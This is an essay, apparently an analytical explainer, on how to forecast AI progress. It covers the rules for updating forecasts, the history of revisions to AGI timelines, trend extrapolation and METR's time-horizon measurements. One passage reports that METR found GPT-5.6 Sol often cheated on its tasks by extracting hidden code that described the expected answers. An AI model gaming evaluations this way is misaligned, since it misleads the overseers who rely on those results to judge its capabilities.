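| AI forecasts since 2021 | Yes, unless forecasters have changed their methods | Yes for the questions, no for the starting date | For some forecasters |
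| One forecaster's own record | Yes, until the forecaster changes method | Yes | Usually too few cases to tell |

Steady cost declines do best on the third check, and some evidence suggests the lesson applies to AI. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that extended the current trend did as well as the participants' median forecast. But these cases only justify moving a forecast as far as the trend, and give no reason to expect AI to beat it.

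The surprises in AI forecasts since 2021 have the most relevant causes, but that starting date is suspicious because people chose it after seeing that the large surprises began around then. Starting with the 2016 survey would also include the games and household tasks for which researchers' predictions were too early.

The right correction also depends on whose forecast is being corrected. The Hypermind forecasters' first prediction for MATH was 37.6 points too low. Steinhardt's median forecast for the following year was slightly too high, and adding 37.6 points would have taken it above 100%. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would have benefited from a large upward correction. Forecasters therefore need to compare themselves with people who used similar methods, which leaves even fewer comparable cases.

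None of these classes provides a fair test of forecasts of human-level AI, because until such a system exists, the only forecasts anyone can score are those that predicted it too early.

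## Does a run of past surprises justify expecting another?

If forecasters who have underestimated AI several times think it will probably beat their next forecast too, they should raise that forecast now, until they no longer expect it to be too low on average.

The rule behind this is that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities a forecaster expects to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone is forecasting event X and is about to learn whether an AI system has passed a relevant test. Then

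P(X) = P(pass) × P(X if it passes) + P(fail) × P(X if it fails)

P(X if it passes) is the forecaster's probability of X after seeing a pass, and P(X if it fails) is their probability after seeing a fail. The right side is therefore the average of the later forecasts, and the left side is today's forecast.

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to fear of AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Many people became more worried about an AI catastrophe each time a better model came out, even if they had expected better models. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

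In practice, the same person may say 18%, because they guess in advance that a scary GPT-6 would only raise their estimate to 20%. That mistake could cost them money. They might agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 after a catastrophe. The price is $30, and the sale happens only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. They expect to value the ticket at $20 in that case, so this looks like a good deal. When a scary smart GPT-6 arrives, they value the ticket at $50 but still have to sell it for $30.

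Carlsmith had made a similar mistake in an earlier report, where he estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built, but on reflection Carlsmith expected to be much more worried than that once it existed.

The rule also means that the chance of a forecaster's probability later growing *x*-fold can be at most 1/*x*. A 60% chance of doubling, for example, would make the average later value at least 1.2 times today's, which breaks the rule. A superforecaster who in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of an olympiad gold medal by 2025 should have put the chance of ever raising that forecast to 50% at less than 5%.

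### Why the direction can still be predictable

Gregory Lewis, who writes about forecasting, has shown that a good forecast can be more likely to move in one direction than the other, though people often take the rule to mean that rises and falls should be equally likely. The rule fixes only the average of the later forecasts, so a small move in one direction can be much more likely than a large move in the other.

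In January 2022, for example, Emmanuel Macron had about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. A forecaster who believed this should also have expected the next news to favour him. Good news might have been twice as likely as bad and raised the forecast to 63%, while bad news, being more surprising, might have lowered it to 54%. Weighted by those odds, the average forecast after the news would still have been 60%. The forecaster could therefore expect to revise upwards two times out of three, yet have no reason to do so before the news arrived.

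Forecasts on questions with a deadline also drift because less time remains for the event to happen. If an event could happen at any time before the end of the year, its forecast probability should fall a little each week it doesn't happen, and jump to 100% if it does.

The same thing happens with forecasts of dates. Suppose a technology has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year. Until it arrives, the median remaining wait is always about 20 years, so the median date moves one year later with each year that passes. A forecaster who reasons this way gives the same forecasts as one who says "20 years" every year without learning from the evidence.

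The averaging rule applies to the mean date, but AI forecasters usually publish medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to 2030 and a 40% chance to 2050, and will soon find out which is right. Their median is 2030 and their mean is 2038. The median can only stay where it is or move 20 years later, even though the forecast is consistent.

Lewis also explains how a worse forecaster can appear to be ahead of everyone else. Suppose there are ten events, and the consensus correctly gives each a 90% chance. A bolder forecaster says 99% for all ten. Nine of the events happen. In each of those nine cases, the bolder forecaster was closer to the truth, and the consensus moved towards their forecast as evidence came in.

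But the bold forecaster was badly wrong about the tenth event. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, is 0.180 for the consensus and 0.196 for the bold forecaster, and lower is better. Nobody could have seen this when only the first few events had been settled, all in the bold forecaster's favour. Similarly, the consensus has moved towards people who have long given earlier dates for advanced AI than it did. This would happen if they were better forecasters, but it might also happen for a while if they were only more extreme.

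### Is steady drift a sign of poor reasoning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a run of past surprises often justifies expecting another. In a Facebook post, he wrote that a slightly better reasoner spends life watching other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" toward views the better reasoner reached six years earlier. In April 2022, Metaculus users moved their forecast date for general AI about five years earlier because of evidence that had not changed Yudkowsky's mind. He asked what they would say if they had to predict what their forecast would be three years later.

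When the Metaculus date moved again, Yudkowsky claimed a successful prediction. Jotto999 (2022) objected to claims of this kind in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. In the argument that followed, one participant pointed out that large moves in the date were easy to predict. Over the next three years, they gave an 80% chance that it would at some point move at least five years earlier and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both happened, as the date went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, and later to March 2038.

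The same participant agreed that Metaculus forecasts sometimes drift in ways that break the averaging rule, but attributed this to forecasts going out of date. The site has thousands of questions, and keeping forecasts current takes more time than most unpaid users will give. Noticing an outdated forecast doesn't show that someone would do better across the whole site.

Drift is still some evidence that forecasters revise too slowly, which is a common failing. A reader of Lewis's argument guessed that the drift seen on Metaculus was about twice as likely if users revise too slowly as if they revise correctly, but said the factor of two was made up. Using that factor, someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would then give slow revision a two-thirds chance.

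Calibration is a better test than a run of surprises. If events that a group gives an 80% chance happen 95% of the time, the group is too cautious, whichever way its forecasts have moved. But measuring calibration requires many resolved questions, and there are few about advanced AI.

Drift in forecasts also looks more predictable in hindsight than it was. If a vaccine turns out to be unusually effective, and researchers had no reason to expect that, their early estimates will have been too low. They will have raised them with each new trial, even if they reasoned perfectly. Similarly, if AI progress since 2021 was unusually fast by any standard available in 2021, even an ideal forecaster would have kept moving their dates earlier.

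### Correcting someone else's forecast

The averaging rule applies to a forecaster's own expectations. An observer who knows the forecaster's record can, without contradiction, expect the forecaster to be surprised again and adjust the forecast before using it. The size of the adjustment depends on how much of the record reflects a lasting bias.

In this invented example, a forecaster predicted how long nine AI milestones would take, and on average they arrived in 55% of the predicted time. If we measure the errors in natural logarithms, arriving in half the predicted time counts as an error of the same size as arriving in twice the predicted time. The average error is then about −0.6, the logarithm of 0.55.

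The observer needs two more numbers. The first is the noise in a single forecast, or how much even an unbiased forecaster's errors vary from one question to the next. Its standard deviation here is 0.8, a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. The second is how large a bias the observer thought plausible before seeing the record. The observer's prior for the bias has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives about a two-thirds chance that a forecaster's events typically arrive in 61% to 165% of the predicted time.

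The best estimate of the bias is the average error multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.8²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of independent errors. With nine errors, the weight is 0.78 and the estimated bias is −0.47, so events typically arrive in 63% of the predicted time, and a ten-year forecast becomes 6.3 years.

AI milestones are seldom independent, because one new model can reach several of them. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the nine errors carry only as much information about lasting bias as a smaller number of independent ones:

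effective number = 9 / (1 + 8*r*)

If *r* is 0.6, the effective number of milestones is about 1.5, the weight falls to 0.38, and the corrected ten-year forecast is 8.0 years. Collecting more cases of the same kind would hardly help. With 90 milestones instead of nine, the effective number would rise only to 1.7 and the corrected forecast would be 7.9 years.

This calculation assumes that whatever linked the nine errors has stopped operating, perhaps because they all came from a burst of progress that has ended. If the same cause will also affect the next forecast, the correlation has the opposite effect, because nine errors that agree are very good evidence about that cause. The observer should then correct for nearly all of the average error.

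| How the observer treats the nine errors | Weight given to the average error | A ten-year forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 10 years |
| Correlated, and the shared cause has ended | 0.38 | 8.0 years |
| Independent | 0.78 | 6.3 years |
| Correlated, and the shared cause continues | 0.96 | 5.6 years |
| Takes them at face value | 1 | 5.5 years |

Two people can agree about the whole record of past surprises and still disagree about whether to shorten a ten-year forecast to eight years or to less than six. They need to know why the earlier forecasts were wrong, and they can't learn that by counting more surprises. For example, if forecasters underestimated AI because companies spent more on computing power than anyone expected, the two people need to check whether today's forecasts still assume too little spending.

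The result also depends on the starting assumption about bias. An observer who thought large biases were common, and used 1.0 instead of 0.5, would get 6.5 years instead of 8.0 in the case where the shared cause has ended.

Even if the observer is right to expect the milestone sooner than forecast, they should still not be surprised if it comes later. In the eight-year case, there is about a two-thirds chance that the milestone takes between 3.3 and 19.5 years, and about a 40% chance that it takes longer than the original ten.

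The correction should be smaller if the forecaster has already learned from the same nine errors. Suppose the estimated bias was −0.23, as in the eight-year case, and the forecaster has since removed half of it. A new ten-year forecast should then become 8.9 years, or stay at ten if the forecaster has removed all of the bias. A forecaster who would once have said ten years may now say eight, and applying the full correction to that forecast would correct the same bias twice, giving 6.4 years.

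The best evidence that a forecaster has learned from a surprise is the accuracy of their later forecasts, as with Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023. Without that evidence, an observer can at least check whether the forecaster has changed the assumption that caused the errors. The record must also include any milestones that were not reached by their forecast dates.

### Do old revisions predict new ones?

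Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can calculate the average error of forecasts of it. But forecasters have revised those forecasts many times, and the economist William Nordhaus devised a test that needs only the revisions. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), he calls a forecast efficient if it reflects all the information available when the forecaster made it. That information includes earlier forecasts, so past revisions of an efficient forecast should not help predict the next one.

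If an agency raises its forecast of the 2030 oil price by $10, and such a rise is usually followed a year later by another of $4, the agency could have noticed the pattern and raised the forecast by $14 in the first place. Nordhaus looked for such patterns by following successive forecasts of the same event, whereas most earlier studies had compared forecasts of different events. He ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of them, revisions tended to be followed by further revisions in the same direction, which means the forecasters had taken in news too slowly.

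If AI forecasters also underreact to news, anyone who sees them move their dates earlier should expect them to do so again. If they overreact, they should usually move their dates back later after moving them earlier. The kind of rational drift Lewis describes passes the test over enough events, because occasional large reversals offset the many small moves, but it can fail over a few events because the large reversal may not have happened yet.

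Surveys of AI researchers provide only two revisions to compare. The date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. Both revisions went in the same direction, but nobody could have predicted the second from the size of the first. Grace and colleagues surveyed different people each time and drew on six conferences in 2023 instead of two, though they found the extra conferences made little difference to the answers.

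At least one later revision went in the wrong direction. In the 2023 survey, the researchers expected AI to solve a Millennium-level problem around 2050. In the next survey, they moved the date to about 2054, but AI solved one in 2026.

Metaculus users' forecast date for advanced general AI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2026). At the start of that year, the first models trained to reason at length had made many people expect AGI soon. They hoped that training on mathematics and programming would also make AI much better at messier work, such as organising an event, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the new models' improvement also turned out to come from giving them more time to think, which companies could not afford to keep increasing at the same rate.

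Weeks after recording this explanation, 80,000 Hours added an update saying that experts were shortening their forecasts again, after Anthropic and OpenAI both released much better coding models on the same day in early February. 80,000 Hours suggested that opinion had shifted too far in 2025 and was probably now shifting too far back. If so, forecasters were overreacting to new developments rather than responding too slowly.

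Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, have left the most detailed record. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates they have given for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures below come from a later update, in which Kokotajlo and colleagues moved these medians earlier by about a year and a half.

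| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

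The earliest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's dates for 2018 and early 2020 are guesses based on the probability he then gave to human-level AI by 2040, and his November 2020 date was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row up to April 2025, then later twice, then earlier again. Kokotajlo's moved earlier until the end of 2022, stayed at 2027 for two years, moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and then moved earlier. Nordhaus found runs like these in economic forecasts. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's runs are weak evidence, though. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, five in a row would share a direction 1 time in 16. The two forecasters also work together and respond to the same news, so their runs are not independent.

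Some of Lifland's reasons do suggest slow learning. In mid-2024 he moved his forecast to 2035, which he attributes at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Those people had mostly held their views for a while. His 2021 forecast of 2060 came partly from discounting the dates given by people drawn to AI safety, because he assumed they were inclined to expect AGI too soon. By his own later estimates, that discount moved his forecast in the wrong direction.

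Other revisions responded to evidence from new models. In April 2026, after new models continued the faster trend that began in 2024, both forecasters lowered their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's software engineers from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

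Other forecasters changed direction at about the same time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved their dates later during 2025, while Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Of the prominent people who had published at least two comparable dates, everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. When so many people move in the same direction at once, their revisions are closer to one shared revision than to a dozen separate ones.

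A reader who expected each revision to go in the same direction as the last would have done well in 2023 and 2024. The same approach would have failed at the start of 2025, just before most of these forecasters moved their forecasts later, and again at the start of 2026, just before they moved them earlier.

### The November 2026 update

The largest recent revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the pace of progress at the company had roughly doubled. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected such AI in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down, and put the chance of AGI, as they define it, before 2028 at 35–65%.

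A move this large can be rational if the evidence is new and surprising. Such a rapid acceleration was very unlikely in their models, and METR had seen information that outsiders had not. But outsiders still cannot examine most of that information. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's researchers were unsure how to combine all the evidence.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a version of Yudkowsky's complaint in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, arguing that anyone who made a major revision because of the METR report had probably made a mistake beforehand. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate that AI development was going at least 1.5 times as fast as before, and people at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that progress was speeding up.

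This applies Nordhaus's idea fairly, since an efficient forecast would have included those public statements. But a company's claims about its own progress deserve less weight than an outside assessment, so it was reasonable to revise forecasts somewhat when METR supported those claims. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If Zvi is right about both the delay and the overreaction, the next revision could be in either direction.

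The forecasters' track record would not have prepared them for what happened in November. Events in 2025 had moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*, so correcting for that error would have led them to expect slower progress. Their later revision also doesn't show that the earlier dates were wrong, since it is only a change of opinion. If AI that can replace the best researchers does not arrive until 2031, the dates from early 2026 will look more accurate than the revised ones.

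### Lifland's 2022 exchange

Lifland had considered the argument from surprise four years earlier, in a 2022 review of his own forecasting record. He wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on the MATH and MMLU tests. He had raised his probability of transformative AI by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%, and moved his median estimate for its arrival from 2060 to 2050.

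One reader thought Lifland should go further. Since all the forecasts seemed to be wrong in the same direction, the reader wrote, we should probably expect human-level AI sooner than forecast too. Lifland replied that he did not want a few results to change his mind too much. An earlier analysis of Metaculus questions had found weak evidence that users expected *more* AI progress than occurred. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh that finding.

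The reader has been more accurate about direction. Lifland's median was 2038 by January 2024 and 2031 by April 2025, and it later moved back to 2035, still well before 2050. No such AI exists yet, so we can so far check Lifland's 2022 date only against Lifland's own later forecasts.

But the reader also recommended relying less on detailed reasoning about AI and more on general rates of technological progress. The reader got a median wait of about 35 years from a self-described sketchy collection of technical challenges and when people solved them. That wait would have put human-level AI in 2057, later than Lifland's date. The reader then proposed shortening it because machine learning was advancing quickly, but didn't say by how much. So only half of this advice pointed in the direction Lifland later took.

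Lifland was right that two closely related test results could not support a large change. With the worked example's invented figures, two errors averaging −0.6 with a correlation of 0.6 would have cut his 28-year wait to about 23 years, moving his median from 2050 to 2045. By April 2025 he had moved it about four times as far. As far as he remembers, much of the rest of that shift came from evidence that did not exist in 2022, including GPT-4 and higher scores than he expected on machine-learning research problems.

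## When is extrapolating an AI trend overconfident?

Forecasters could avoid many of these revisions by extending a measured trend, a method that did well in the 2022 tournament. But most records of AI progress cover only a few years, and a forecast that extends one can change severalfold depending on the choice of measure, starting date or type of curve.

### Ceilings

Exponential growth always ends, often by turning into an S-curve that rises quickly, slows and levels off. The standard version, the logistic curve, is

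level = *K* / (1 + e^(*−rt*))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *t* is the time since the midpoint, when the level is half of *K*. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to the exponential *K* × e^(*rt*). The exponential is higher by a fraction e^(*rt*), which is 1/9, or about 11%, when the S-curve is at a tenth of its ceiling. After only about 3.2 more doublings, the exponential reaches the midpoint, where it is twice as high as the S-curve.

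| S-curve's level, as a share of its ceiling | Exponential is higher by | Doublings left until the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 11% | 3.2 |
| 20% | 25% | 2 |
| 50% | 100% | 0 |

Measurements of AI are far too rough to reveal an 11% gap. For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% range from 170 to 729. If time horizons double every four months, the trend could be 13 months from its midpoint without any sign of it in the data.

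The same arithmetic makes confident predictions of a slowdown premature. If today's horizon is 12 hours, ceilings of 120 hours and 12,000 hours would have produced nearly the same curve so far. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not fit an S-curve because tiny changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. Anyone predicting that AI will soon level off needs a reason other than the curve itself, such as a shortage of chips.

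A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, argued that predictions that a trend will stop have a worse record than predictions that it will continue, even though every trend ends eventually. The IEA's flat forecasts for solar installations support this, but the extrapolation that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 does not. Alexander suggested assigning equal odds to progress that is slower than the trend, close to it, or faster. That gives a two-thirds chance that AI at least roughly keeps up with the trend, but the equal split is a guess.

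Test scores do have a known ceiling. If a score rises from 50% to 70% in a year, a straight line predicts 90% the next year and an impossible 110% the year after. The usual solution is to extend the line in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the score as a fraction. On this scale, 50% is 0 and 70% is 0.85, so the next two values are 1.69 and 2.54, or 84% and 93%. The scale also corrects Todd's mistake about low scores, since a rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 and a rise from 10% to 20% adds 0.81.

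Log-odds suit tests because, in a common model, the log-odds of answering a question correctly are proportional to the gap between the AI's ability and the question's difficulty. If ability improves steadily, the log-odds rise steadily too. This relationship is only approximate for a test with both easy and hard questions, and the analyst should first adjust for lucky guesses and for broken questions that nobody can answer.

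A forecast can extrapolate on the right scale and still get the rate of progress wrong. FrontierMath scores rose from 24% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Extending that rise in a straight line gives 57% for the end of 2026, and extending it in log-odds gives only 60%, but AI had already scored 94% by September 2026.

### Which rate?

A five-hour time horizon would grow to about 16 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months, or to 40 hours if it doubled every four months.

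Ajeya Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. She recalls in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. She put a 20% chance on the horizon being under about 15 hours and a 20% chance on it being over about 40. Her range covered little more than the difference between the two doubling rates, which left almost no room for other errors.

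Two weeks later METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks, with 228 instead of 170, and re-estimated the trend.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Five hours after a year, old tasks | Five hours after a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 23 hours | 35 hours |
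| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 51 hours | 87 hours |

With the new tasks, changing only the starting date moves the forecast from 18 hours to 87. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would change the trend even if AI had improved at the same pace. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that by October, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158. Over a year, that range alone means a five-hour time horizon could grow to anywhere from 25 to 57 hours.

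METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert, and later lowered the estimate to about 12. Even with the lower figure, Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too low. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, although it solved only four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, which would require it to double about every three months.

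Nobody has been able to check either forecast properly, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Depending on the choice, the model was below Cotra's original range or far above it. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

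Comparing several measures gives better evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined METR's time horizon, a general capability index, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the first three. A separate trend line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fit the data best. These models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

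Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies had not concentrated their training on problems of that kind. The three measures on which progress did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The faster rate is therefore a reasonable basis for forecasting progress on similar tests, but a risky one for forecasting AI's progress at everything.

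Extending a trend from a single new model is even riskier. After Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored far above the trend in April 2026, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered a future speed-up of about three times. A horizon that had been doubling every three months would then double every month, growing about 4,000-fold in a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that the jump could be a fluke, or that an unusually large increase in computing power could have brought later progress forward.

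### Curves that reach infinity

The original forecasting model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve steeper than an exponential, in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 the writer titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the modellers had little evidence for the 10% figure and that their curve fitted METR's past data poorly.

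The curve also reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes four months, the total time for an endless series of doublings, including the first, is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

This means the forecast depends surprisingly little on how capable AI is at the start. The example below sets the goal at a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work.

| Starting horizon | Time to reach 167 hours, doubling every 4 months | Time if each doubling takes 10% less |
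|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 months | 22 months |
| 3.6 seconds | 69 months | 34 months |

On the steeper curve, starting with a horizon a thousand times shorter delays the result by only a year, so the forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

The modellers accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but defended the steeper curve. They argued that an AI that could do any task a person can do would have no maximum task length, so its horizon would eventually have to outgrow any exponential. They also argued that going from one-year to two-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

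Cotra gives a related reason the curve might steepen. Someone debugging a program has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a year-long project usually consists of smaller jobs that different people can do. If AI agents that can do 80-hour tasks could divide such projects among themselves, they might be able to complete projects of any length. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that neatly might take two months. These are good reasons to include a steeper curve in a forecast, but they don't show when the curve should steepen or by how much.

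Early results favoured slower growth. In tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter noted that the steep curve implied an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes that August. In December METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. But Mythos Preview reached just over three hours the following spring. The steep curve had been too fast, and eight months of doubling every four months from GPT-5's 25 minutes would have given only 100 minutes. (METR's change of tasks accounts for part of the difference.)

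Simplifying a model does not guarantee an accurate forecast either. In a research note listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa reduced a later version of the *AI Futures* model to eight parameters and predicted almost complete automation of AI research around 2032. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see what drives the result, but the simplified model may share the original's mistakes.

### Tasks and the people who timed them

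METR's trend also depends on how accurately METR estimates the time people need to complete its tasks. One of the long tasks, described in a review at emptysqua.re, is to speed up a Python program using graphics chips, which takes a specialist about eight hours. In the revised set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

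When METR times people on a task, it averages only the successful attempts. Suppose five people try a task. Two finish in ten hours, and the other three give up but would have needed 30. METR would record about ten hours, making the task look shorter than it is for a typical person. Critics have therefore argued that METR underestimates AI's time horizon. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project.

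An error that affects every task equally would not change the doubling time. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too. Errors that grow or shrink with task length would distort the trend. For example, if people give up more often on longer tasks, METR would underestimate recent horizons most and make progress look too slow. Undetected cheating on long tasks would make it look too fast. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

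Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is too low for dependable work. METR replies that time horizons, the lengths of tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, have grown at similar rates for 50% and 80% success. If so, requiring more reliability mainly delays when AI can handle tasks of a given length. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about 11 times its 80% horizon. That gap is 3.4 doublings, or a delay of about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months. METR expects a similar trend at 99% but has not measured it, because doing so would require many more tasks, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

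Passing an automatic test is also easier than doing acceptable work. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters can turn a forecast of passed tests into a forecast of usable software only if that proportion stays the same or they predict how it will change.

### Running out of inputs

A trend in AI capability depends on growing supplies of computing power, electricity, data and money. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by 2030 developers could probably train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, and that electricity and chips would be the tightest limits. It also estimated that developers would use up public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Companies have since relied more on training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which requires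 less human text but may help less with other work.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a more recent METR investigation inside Anthropic found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress within the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. But it was sure that faster growth in computing power had not caused the company's recent acceleration.

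Investment is harder to predict. Alexander thinks that if investors lost interest, Google or another rich company would buy the data centres cheaply and AI would arrive perhaps a year or two later. One of his readers replied that companies would also stop building new chip factories, so they would add about the same amount of computing power each year. Each doubling of total computing power would then take longer than the last. If companies started with ten units and added ten a year, the first doubling would take one year, the second two and the third four.

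If one input stopped growing, progress would slow without necessarily stopping. In a hypothetical example, developers use four times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms make each unit three times as effective, so effective computing power grows 12-fold. If physical computing power stopped growing, effective computing power would still triple each year. Assuming capability rises with the logarithm of effective computing power, progress would continue at ln 3 / ln 12, or 44% of the old rate, and a four-month doubling time would lengthen to nine months. The real slowdown would probably be greater, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms.

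### Climbing trees to reach the moon

Even a perfectly steady trend may not lead to the goal that people care about. Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised Herbert Simon's forecasts in 1965, used the term "first-step fallacy" for cases where researchers solve an easy version of a problem and assume that more of the same will solve the whole problem. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

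Marcus makes a similar point about Mythos, which he considers a real advance in programming but not evidence of an important step towards superintelligence. The objection applies when someone assumes that AI will be able to replace researchers once it reaches a time horizon of a month or a year, but not when someone only forecasts next year's time horizon on similar tasks.

Researchers first trained language models to predict the next word, and the same line of work later led to systems that prove new theorems. In 2020 a sceptic could reasonably have said that text prediction was the wrong approach to mathematics. This history weakens similar doubts about other abilities, but it does not show that all of them will follow.

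Forecasts across several fields help show how far progress extends. In January 2026, Cotra made ten, two each for game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. When she scored them in August for Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, with several systems having achieved perfect scores at that year's mathematics olympiad. AI was somewhat ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on schedule in video and logistics. It was still far from able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, though she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to suit AI.

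Cotra did not think this automatically meant she should give higher probabilities to much more extreme milestones. In March she had thought her 10% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 was about right, because she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out. But the lack of such a trend does not make automation likely, and she still thought AI was worse than people at research judgment and creativity.

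METR has begun to test such skills directly. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Repeating these tasks with later models would show whether judgment improves as fast as programming, more slowly or hardly at all.

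### Cotra's biological anchors

In her 2020 forecast, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI capable of transforming the economy. She based this on biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up and the total that animal brains performed during evolution. She then used trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms to estimate when a developer could afford that much, and got a median date of about 2052.

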